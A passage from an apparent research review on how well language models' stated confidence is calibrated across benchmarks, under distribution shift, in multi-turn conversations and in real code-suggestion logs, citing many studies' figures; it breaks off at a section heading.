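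Calibration results on SimpleQA also depended on how Wei and colleagues measured confidence. The OpenAI models' stated confidence was consistently too high. When the team asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence, o1-preview was roughly calibrated. Both methods used the same selected questions, so the selection cannot explain the difference.

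### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Even without a filter, a benchmark's difficulty affects the calibration it reports. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six question sets, with a preregistered analysis plan. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

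That nine-point average hides large differences in both directions. These are the results for two of the models on four of the sets:

| Question set | GPT-4o: confidence / accuracy | o3: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school test | 86% / 36% | 82% / 97% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 93% / 85% | 83% / 86% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92% / 97% | 83% / 98% |
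| Reading questions from the SAT, a college admissions test | 79% / 93% | 76% / 98% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by fifty points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by fourteen on the reading questions. The reasoning model o3 found the same puzzles easy and was underconfident on them. A benchmark therefore has no fixed difficulty of its own, and the same set can make an older model look overconfident and its successor underconfident. (The logic figures rest on only 86 of 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply.)

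These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Each prompt gives the sex and minimum age of an American. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US government life tables, so nobody has to judge how hard a question is.

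With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of falling within the margin. With a margin of twenty years, they were underconfident. Their average confidence was 80.5%, while the actual chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than their accuracy did. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does between easy and hard tasks.

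The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models. The team measured how much overconfidence grew as the best achievable accuracy fell. Roughly, a slope of 1 means that confidence did not respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it fell as much as the achievable accuracy did. The slope averaged 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Michael and colleagues also warn that LifeEval's questions are all alike and its results might not carry over to other tasks.

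If a model behaves this way, a benchmark harder than users' questions will exaggerate its overconfidence, and an easier one will hide it. A mix of hard and easy questions can also hide it, because the errors cancel when averaged, as they did for the homework helper.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Difficulty also affects which model looks better calibrated. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9. The one that is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.05, and the one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30, even though their confidence is identical. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons have this problem. In the paper's own data, models with a larger lead in accuracy also tended to have a larger lead in ECE (the correlation is −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better).

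They propose three comparisons that control for accuracy, under the name ACE:

- Instance-aligned comparison uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their experiments this typically kept 78% of the questions.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals that of the other model.
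- Candidate-aligned comparison pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models rate every answer in the pool. This also reveals whether a model favours its own answers.

Yang and colleagues compared large models with small ones, and models with extended reasoning switched on and off, on five data sets with three ways of measuring confidence. In 72% of the 120 cases, at least one of the comparisons overturned the ranking by ordinary ECE. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten points. In some settings, reversals were more common in the reasoning tests than in the size tests, at up to 65%, which suggests that part of the apparent calibration gain from reasoning is a gain in accuracy. All the models were open, and the team has yet to test whether the adjusted rankings predict anything useful, such as which model is better at deciding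 when to abstain.

The reweighting can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. To compare a model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 50% of the time, it gives each right answer from the stronger model a weight of 0.625 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.5. Wrong answers thus count four times as much as right ones, as they did in the filtered benchmark at the start of this section. If the stronger model's confidence is always 0.8 and the weaker one's is always 0.5, both are perfectly calibrated, but reweighting lowers the stronger model's accuracy to 50% and so gives it an ECE of 0.3.

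Distribution-aligned comparison is therefore useful for seeing how two models' confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Users can't rely on it to check whether answers the stronger model gives with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time on a given set of questions. They can check that with the ordinary comparison of confidence and accuracy, provided that the questions resemble their own.

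### ConfidenceBench

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions instead of drawing on existing data sets or using a model to filter questions. There are fifty questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. The researchers keep the questions private to keep them out of training data.

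Each of the fifteen models answered every question three times. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. One human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105.

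The unknowable questions show how the answer options can affect measured calibration. The better models usually gave their answers to these questions a confidence of 25%, which is appropriate for a blind guess among four options, but they were right far more often than that, presumably because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. The benchmark counts this as underconfidence, though a person asking about the kiosk in a chat would not provide any options.

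ffrench-Constant and colleagues state several limits. Stated confidence may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt. The questions are few, in English and all multiple choice, so the results may not extend to other languages, long answers or conversations. Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them.

### Other differences from everyday use

Multiple-choice options raise accuracy because a model can guess among them or rule some out. Unless its confidence rises as much, the model will look less overconfident than it would on the same questions without options. The closest measurement comes from Kadavath and colleagues, whose models became less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced an option.

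With a fixed format, researchers must also decide how to handle replies that don't fit it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that an unsure model may hedge or write "moderately confident" where the format requires a number. Dropping such replies leaves the more confident ones and makes the model look more overconfident. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". ffrench-Constant and colleagues expect dropping refusals to have the opposite effect, because models that refuse the hardest questions would look better calibrated than they are. They therefore scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. Either effect could occur, depending on whether the model would have been unsure or confidently wrong on the dropped questions. Neither paper measures the size of the effect.

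Most benchmarks consist of separate questions, but users follow up, add details and object to answers. If an early mistake carries over into later answers and the model's confidence doesn't drop, calibration will look better on single questions than it is in conversation. Researchers have run multi-turn experiments, which belong with the other controlled tests of shift.

**Questions that always have an answer.** Users also ask questions that rest on a false premise or lack a necessary detail. Any confident answer to such a question is a mistake, so a benchmark without them should make a model look better calibrated than it is in use. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of a system that answers questions about business data. Its developers fitted a confidence model on answerable questions only, then tested it on a set where some questions called for clarification first.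 The confidence model's ECE was 0.337, against 0.189 for the hand-written rule it was meant to replace. The test covered only 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were right, and the miscalibration came from the 13 that the system should not have given.

**An answer key that is wrong or too narrow makes a model look more overconfident**, because some right answers count as wrong. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. One question had two right answers, because the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in a biology, chemistry and health subset. A model that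 answered every question correctly with full confidence could therefore look about three percentage points overconfident on SimpleQA and, if the experts were always right, about fifteen on Humanity's Last Exam.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong makes faulty answer keys more common. Suppose 2% of 10,000 candidate questions have a faulty key, and the models used for filtering miss 10% of the rest. The filter keeps 980 sound questions and all 200 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up 17% of the benchmark. But faulty keys can explain only a small part of the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, which were 73% or more.

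Some researchers have changed a benchmark's answer key or grading. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam and classified its errors by whether they were in the question, the answer or the worked solution. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) changed SimpleQA's grading instructions so that a correct answer would not lose credit for being less specific than the key. The effect of such repairs on calibration is easy to measure, since it only requires grading the same answers twice, but both papers had other aims.

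**Test items seen in training.** When a benchmark's questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one model on ordinary examples and another on a mixture that included three copies of six benchmarks. Average accuracy on those benchmarks was 42.5% for the first model and 53.3% for the second. This can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, gets 70% of new questions right and has memorised a fifth of the benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 76%, so it appears overconfident by 4 percentage points on the benchmark but is overconfident by 10 on users' new questions.

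Training on a benchmark's questions should also raise the model's confidence in its answers to them. *PaCoST* (2024) defines contamination as training that raises the probability of the answer in the answer key, and uses the model's confidence to detect it. High confidence is justified on a memorised question, so calibration still looks better on the benchmark than in deployment. Easy questions may benefit more, since *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data.

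Measurements of contamination mostly concern accuracy. Michael and colleagues come closest to measuring its effect on calibration. They had another model judge which LifeEval replies drew on the government life tables, and it found strong evidence of this in 22% of all replies and 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the half of the replies with no evidence of it, the models were still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The models with the most exposure had fewer than fifty of these replies each, too few to tell how much exposure had improved their calibration. *LeakScale* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which researchers control the exposure and measure the change in score. The same design would work for calibration error.

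### What curated questions are good for

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right, and for most user questions nobody has checked. SimpleQA had two people answer each question independently and required sources from at least two websites. That is practical for a few thousand questions that many researchers will reuse, but not for every question a chatbot receives.

Researchers can also ask a fixed set of questions repeatedly. Wei and colleagues could ask each question 100 times because the questions and answers are short and easy to grade. Researchers can also give the same questions to next year's model, or to people. *GRACE* (2025), for instance, compares the calibration of models and humans on the same questions, which expert writers designed to mislead models. Editors check that the questions are clear, so that a model's mistakes reflect its own limits rather than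 bad wording. Nobody could have found the LifeEval slopes in ordinary traffic, where difficulty changes together with topic and phrasing.

Choosing questions because a model fails them is useful for studying rare mistakes. If a model is confidently wrong once in 200 answers, someone would have to check about 40,000 random answers to find 200 such mistakes. Question writers who try to make the model fail can collect them much faster. The resulting set can show which questions cause confident mistakes and whether a new model still makes them. Estimating how often users will encounter these mistakes, however, requires a random sample of users' questions.

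## How far does calibration degrade in experiments that control the shift?

To measure how a shift affects calibration, researchers need labelled examples with and without the shift. They train or recalibrate a model on one set, test it on similar examples, then test it again on examples that differ in a known way. The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2019 and used mostly images.

### Damaged pictures

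Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on two image sets, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with 1,000. They then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, Gaussian blur among them, at five strengths each. This gave 80 damaged versions of each test set, with the same correct answers as the originals. They compared an ordinary network with several ways of improving its confidence:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged held-out pictures.
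- An ensemble of ten networks, trained separately from different random starting points. The ensemble averages their probabilities.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run and averages the results of many runs.
- Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights and averages over samples from that range.

Applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer takes less compute, but it did little or nothing to improve calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

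These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) for four of the methods, given as the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over the 80 damaged versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
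| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undamaged and lightly damaged images, but ECE rose quickly as the damage increased. The temperature fitted on clean images was too low for badly damaged ones, and ECE was above 0.18 on a quarter of the damaged versions of CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling still gave a lower ECE than the ordinary network at every quartile on both image sets.

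Temperature scaling made calibration worse on advertising data, where the task was to predict whether someone would click on an ad. Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by replacing a growing share of the category values with random ones. The median ECE was 0.097 for the ordinary network and 0.113 after temperature scaling. The ensemble didn't help either, with a median ECE of 0.100.

The ensemble did better on pictures because separately trained networks disagree more on pictures unlike their training data, so the ensemble's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If two networks both give "frog" a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9, but if one gives 0.9 to "frog" and the other gives 0.9 to "truck", neither class can average more than 0.5. The ensemble's size alone doesn't explain the result, since doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium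 or high damage. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

These image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested newer classifiers and found that the most recent models, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration decayed less under shift. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, which suggests that architecture matters a great deal. The ECEs from 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how much a current classifier's calibration would degrade. They do show that a classifier can have a low ECE on clean pictures and a high one on damaged pictures, so each new model needs to be tested separately.

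### Recalibration on one question set, testing on another

Language models offer a cleaner test of recalibration, because researchers can keep the test questions the same and change only the data used to fit the correction. Zollo, Wang and Zemel did this in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), using a method that needs no answer key. They had the model answer each question twice, recorded whether the two answers agreed, and fitted a function that maps a confidence score to the chance of agreement. That chance becomes the new confidence. Once the function is fitted, the model has to answer each new question only once.

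The simple variant averages the model's token probabilities over the whole response and passes the average through a non-decreasing step function. The learned variant trains a small predictor to predict agreement from the model's internal activations, then applies a similar step function to its output. Both treat agreement as a stand-in for correctness, which fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

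The team tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and PolyMath, and six of the models on three sets of factual questions. In the matched tests, the data for fitting came from the same set as the test questions. In the transfer tests, it came from another set of the same type. These are the average ECEs:

| Source of confidence | Maths, matched | Maths, transferred | Factual, matched | Factual, transferred |
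|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Simple variant | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned variant | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Raw token probabilities involve no fitting, and their ECE is nearly the same in the matched and transferred columns, so the test questions were about equally difficult for calibration in both. The simple variant's error tripled on mathematics because its function was fitted to the wrong set of problems. Recalibration cut the raw error by more than half on matched data but increased it by almost 40% after the transfer.

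Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from one set to another. The two mathematics sets differed considerably in difficulty. The nine models averaged 91% accuracy on GSM8K and 78% on PolyMath, from which the team took problems in eight languages. A Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87% to 46%. If answers with the same token probability are right more often on GSM8K, a function fitted there will produce confidence that is too high on PolyMath, and one fitted on PolyMath will produce confidence that is too low on GSM8K.

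The learned variant held up better, but on mathematics its ECE of 0.095 was barely below the 0.101 achieved without fitting. On factual questions, both variants still cut the raw error considerably. They also helped when the team fitted them on one group of PolyMath's languages and tested them on another, lowering the raw ECE from 0.135 to 0.081 with the simple variant and 0.076 with the learned one.

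On matched data, the simple variant had a lower average ECE than the learned one over all 36 combinations of model and question set (0.069 against 0.083), so someone choosing between them on that data would have picked the simple one. The learned variant, however, did better under each of the three kinds of shift. Agreement among 100 answers had the lowest ECE under all three, but generating 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, and the calibration error on factual questions was still 0.14.

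### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

Developers can train a model to state calibrated confidence instead of correcting it afterwards. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward was higher for a right answer and lower the further the stated confidence was from its target.

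Their model outputs a confidence score twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it answers. The target for the first score is the share of its attempts at that problem that are correct. The target for the second is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reported results use the second score.

The team trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on 1,000 similar problems and three other sets. The first was 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions with short answers.

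| Test set | 7B: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | 30B: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Matched mathematics | 78% / 0.028 / 0.806 | 82% / 0.022 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38% / 0.093 / 0.585 | 58% / 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% / 0.082 / 0.809 | 57% / 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% / 0.296 / 0.669 | 5% / 0.399 / 0.673 |

The larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, but its ECE on SimpleQA was eighteen times as high as on mathematics. Even for a single model, then, how far calibration degrades depends on the new questions.

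The models became less confident on SimpleQA, but not by enough to match their drop in accuracy. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so the smaller model's average confidence was at least 0.75 on the matched problems and at most 0.35 on SimpleQA. Its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points and its confidence by at least 40. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.72 before the calibration training, so training on mathematics alone removed more than half of that error on a very different kind of question.

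Models trained only to get answers right did much worse. The 30-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.942 on SimpleQA with an accuracy of 5%, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question.

**Matched results were a poor guide to results under shift.** Finlay and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on matched problems was 0.023, practically the same as the main model's 0.022. Under shift, its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, compared with 0.025 for the main model, and 0.756 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.399. The matched results did include a warning sign, an AUROC of 0.508. The model gave nearly the same confidence to every problem, and that confidence happened to match its average accuracy on mathematics.

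The team also swapped the two training targets, so that confidence before reasoning had to predict whether the single answer was correct and confidence afterwards had to predict the overall success rate. For the smaller model, the swap slightly improved ECE on matched problems (0.024 against 0.028), but on SimpleQA the swapped version had an ECE of 0.529, against 0.296 for the original. AUROC on the matched problems was only slightly lower for the swapped version (0.790 against 0.806), so it gave little indication of the worse calibration on SimpleQA.

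The matched figures are somewhat too optimistic because the team saved each model at several points during training and picked the version with the best combination of ECE and AUROC on the same 1,000 problems used for the reported results. This selection explains some of the apparent degradation, but it can't account for a rise from 0.022 to 0.399. The competing methods were simplified versions of published ones, so the comparison is better evidence about the choice of training target than about the original methods.

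### The same question in a chat

Calibration can also change when the questions stay the same. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chatbot through post-training on example replies and human preferences. They also wrap each conversation in a chat template, which marks what the user wrote and what the model wrote. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how each step affects calibration in six open models.

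They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and scored the probability of all four options rather than only the chosen one, so their ECEs are not comparable with the ones above. The average ECE was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 after post-training. It rose to 0.22 when they also applied the chat template. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, ECE went from 0.06 to 0.42. Accuracy improved at both steps, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the worse calibration.

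In a second experiment, the team placed an answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

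"Own answer" here means an answer placed in the model's turn. The team did this with each of the four options, including those the model would not have picked, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of presenting an answer as the model's. The wording of the request for a percentage also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Because three of the four options are always wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence also lowers the ECE in this test. The models' confidence in the four options added up to well over 100% in both settings, and to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be their own. But the same pattern held without fixed options. On school mathematics and an open-ended version of MMLU, average confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for answers in the model's turn, and calibration was worse.

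**Follow-up messages** can do further damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three open chat models factual questions, then replied with messages meant to talk them out of their answers. They measured ECE separately at each turn. With confidence taken from token probabilities, these were the results on TriviaQA:

| Model | ECE at first answer | ECE after one persuasive message |
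|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.1% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 15.5% |

Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Across three question sets, it had just switched away from a right answer in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence went up.

The conversation affected the measured confidence as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues also computed the later answers' token probabilities after the original question alone, without the messages in between. Llama's ECE then stayed between 7% and 9.4% over five turns. These were still the answers it gave under pressure, so much of the rise in ECE must have come from measuring their probabilities with the argument in context. Kim and Kang likewise found that the same answer can have a very different probability after a different prompt. In both cases, developers may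 get better confidence estimates by measuring them outside the conversation that produced the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations at every turn. It kept the ECE below 10% on both turns for all three models. Its calibration worsened only slightly when they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on two other factual sets, though these sets are much more similar to each other than mathematics is to trivia.

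These conversations put more pressure on the model than most do. Every follow-up was meant to make it change its answer, unlike a request for an example or a shorter version. Each conversation also ended once the model changed its answer, so the later turns include only cases in which it hadn't yet done so. The experiment shows that a conversation can ruin calibration, but not how often ordinary conversations do.

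### The same tasks with a different agent

The model can also change while the tasks stay the same, as when a developer fits a confidence estimate to one system and keeps using it after an upgrade. Cao's audit of a predictor that monitors coding agents examines this kind of shift. All ten agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks, so differences in the tasks can't explain the predictor's errors.

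The predictor stopped a run once it was at least 95% confident of either success or failure. The gap of 0.186 for GPT-5 mini's predicted successes therefore means that only 76% to 81% of those runs succeeded.

Most agents had smaller errors. Cao also held out two agents at a time and applied the same predictor to both, so retraining could not explain a difference between them. After correction for each agent's success rate, the median difference in calibration error between two agents was 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures. Two errors stood out and persisted whichever other agents Cao used for training. The median corrected gap was 0.138 for successes of GPT-5 mini and 0.111 for failures of Claude Opus 4.6.

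An average over the ten agents would have made the predictor look fairly safe to use on a new one, and a developer whose new agent was GPT-5 mini would have had no warning from it. Cao tried to repeat the two results on a second set of programming tasks, but one did not meet the criterion set in advance, and the other could not be tested because the predictor never became confident enough to make the prediction. It is therefore unclear whether the errors are characteristic of these agents or only of their runs on this benchmark.

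### Does ranking survive better than the numbers?

Many engineers hope that even if a shift makes confidence scores inaccurate, it will preserve their order. Answers scored 0.9 might no longer be correct 90% of the time, but they would still be correct more often than answers scored 0.6. A few hundred labelled examples from the new setting would then be enough to recalibrate the scores.

For some shifts, ranking holds up by construction even when calibration worsens. Label shift leaves AUROC unchanged. The simple variant of Zollo and colleagues uses a step function that never reverses the order of two answers, though it can give them the same confidence, which slightly reduces ranking quality. When the variant's calibration error on mathematics tripled after the transfer, the token probabilities still determined the order, as they did before.

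Covariate shift can do the opposite, lowering AUROC while leaving calibration intact. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are easy and half are hard. A model answers 95% of the easy ones correctly with confidence 0.95, and 35% of the hard ones correctly with confidence 0.35. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.83. If it is then deployed to specialists who ask only hard questions, its confidence is always 0.35 and it is right 35% of the time, so it is still perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC falls to 0.5, because its confidence varied only with difficulty and all the questions are now hard.

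The CALIBER experiments allow a direct test because Finlay and colleagues report both ECE and AUROC for seven versions of each model: the starting model, one trained only for right answers, and five trained with different confidence targets. They used two model sizes, so there are fourteen models to compare on each new question set.

| New set | Models whose ECE got worse | Models whose AUROC got worse |
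|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| GPQA | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| SimpleQA | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

On TriviaQA, every model became less well calibrated, but most models' confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones at least as well as it had on mathematics. On the other two sets, this separation usually worsened too. The 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model kept a moderate ECE of 0.093 on GPQA, but its AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.585, not far above chance.

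The multiple-choice format explains part of this. A hypothetical model could answer some questions correctly with high confidence and pick at random among four options on the rest, with the same low confidence each time. To get 38% right, it would have to answer about 17% of the questions with high confidence and guess the rest. Its AUROC would be only about 0.73, because its lucky guesses would have the same confidence as its unlucky ones. For the larger model, with 58% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 0.88, compared with a measured 0.731. Both models fell short of what was possible, but by less than a comparison with 1 suggests.

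AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions in each set, as the example with the specialists shows. It may have risen on TriviaQA because the questions there vary more in difficulty than the mathematics problems, rather than because the models became better at judging their answers.

So the claim holds for label shift and for a badly chosen recalibration function, but not when the new questions are all hard for the model. If the model's scores no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, labelled examples can still be used to match average confidence to accuracy, but no correction that uses only the scores can recover the information needed to tell those answers apart.

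### What if confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model?

A model could rank its answers well without any information about its own abilities. A question about an obscure treaty is hard for nearly every model, and one about the capital of France is easy. A model that had learned only which questions look hard would give lower confidence to its answer about the treaty, and this would usually be correct.

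Some of the results above point in this direction. Zollo and colleagues ran their learned variant again with the activations of an outside model, Gemma 3 4B, which read the question and the response. On matched data the AUROC was 0.705, against 0.708 with the answering model's own activations, and the ECEs were also nearly equal. An outsider reading the text could predict a model's agreement with itself about as well as the model's own internal state could, at least with this method. (The predictor still learned from each model's own answers, so it could pick up that model's habits.)

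In the CALIBER experiments, the confidence stated before reasoning can depend only on the question. On the three unfamiliar sets, the 7-billion-parameter model then raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when its answer was wrong. Both changes were in the right direction but small.

There is also evidence that one can measure more than general difficulty. Agreement among 100 of a model's own answers had an average AUROC of 0.836 in the matched tests, compared with 0.705 for the outside reader. A model's repeated answers contain information that is hard to get from a single response.

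Suppose that most models get 85% of chemistry questions and 60% of law questions right, and assign confidences of 0.85 and 0.60. A typical model is then calibrated on any mix of the two. Another model was trained on very little chemistry and gets only 55% of those questions right. If its confidence depends on how hard questions are for most models, it will still assign 0.85 to chemistry questions and be overconfident by thirty points. A benchmark with little chemistry would not reveal this problem before deployment.

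Upgrading a model would also cause problems. If a new version gets better at law but worse at chemistry, its confidence in both should change, even though the general difficulty of the questions has not. Cao's predictor, which learned only from other agents, shows the kind of error that can result. It was about equally accurate for most pairs of new agents but badly wrong on GPT-5 mini's successes.

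If confidence were based on general difficulty, a small model could estimate it for a larger one, and developers could pool labelled examples from many models instead of collecting new ones for each. It would also carry over well between sets of questions on which a model's strengths are typical. It would be least useful for predicting mistakes that a particular model would make but others would not.

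### From test sets to users

Each of these shifts is between two test sets that researchers chose. Ovadia and colleagues' median ECE gives equal weight to each of the 80 kinds of damage, but a roadside camera may be in fog for a week and then not again for months. SimpleQA contains questions that at least one model had failed. Zhang and colleagues' models faced an argument after every answer.

Users might ask easier questions than those in SimpleQA, and a model that is overconfident on SimpleQA might be underconfident on theirs. They may also avoid topics on which the model has already answered them poorly, or ask about things they cannot look up, and no existing test set reproduces the mix of questions that would result. The 30-billion-parameter CALIBER model's measured ECE ranges from 0.025 on one unfamiliar test set to 0.399 on another. Its ECE for a given group of users would depend on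 what they ask, and measuring it takes a sample of their questions with checked answers.

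## What happened when confidence was checked against real users' work?

No published study of ordinary use seems to compare a language model's confidence with whether its answers were right. The largest study records confidence and whether people accepted an answer, but not whether the answer was right. OpenAI has published error rates for conversations like those in ChatGPT, but without the models' confidence. For hospital risk models, researchers have compared predicted risks with what happened to patients over many years.

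### 24.8 million code suggestions

In JetBrains' code editors, a language model suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or dismisses them. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's confidence in a suggestion predicts that choice. The model was JetBrains' 4-billion-parameter Mellum-4b, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the suggested tokens.

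The team first fitted a Platt calibrator on 20,039 curated examples of Java, Python and Kotlin code, chosen not to overlap with the model's training data. In each example they hid a stretch of code, about 65 tokens on average, and had the model fill the gap using the surrounding code and three related files. They scored the result by how many single-character edits it would take to turn it into the hidden code, on a scale from 0 for completely different text to 1 for a perfect copy.

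They then applied the calibrator to logs of 24,767,961 suggestions from 759,983 devices, collected between 1 January and 1 July 2025. Every suggestion had appeared on screen at least once, and the programmer had either accepted or dismissed it. Programmers accepted 26%. The outcome was, in practice, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. The paper describes it as the share of a suggestion that stayed in the code, but partial acceptances made up only 0.059% of the data, and the team rounded these to full acceptance or dismissal.

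| Confidence attached to each suggestion | ECE, curated examples | ECE, user logs | Brier score, user logs | Skill score, user logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.379 | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| After the Platt calibrator | 0.041 | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| 26% every time | – | 0 | 0.192 | 0 |

The Brier skill score in the last column is 1 minus the ratio of two Brier scores, the model's and that of a baseline that always predicts the average acceptance rate. A positive score means that the model's confidence predicts acceptance better than the average does. (The zeros in the bottom row follow from the definitions.)

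Recalibration removed more than two thirds of the calibration error on the logs, but the recalibrated confidence still predicted acceptance slightly worse than a constant guess of 26% would have. This is why Koohestani and colleagues write in their abstract that the calibrator did not, on average, make the confidence signal more reliable, although ECE fell sharply in all three programming languages.

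The calibrator did worse on the logs, where its ECE was more than twice the 0.041 measured on the curated examples. The team measured the 0.041 on the same examples they used for fitting, but a function with two parameters can hardly overfit 20,000 examples. The raw confidence, by contrast, had a lower ECE on the logs than on the curated examples.

A different mix of programming languages doesn't explain the calibrator's higher ECE. When the team fitted a separate calibrator for each language, ECE on the logs fell from 0.096 to 0.083 for Python, rose from 0.082 to 0.100 for Java, and barely changed for Kotlin.

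### How much information did the confidence contain?

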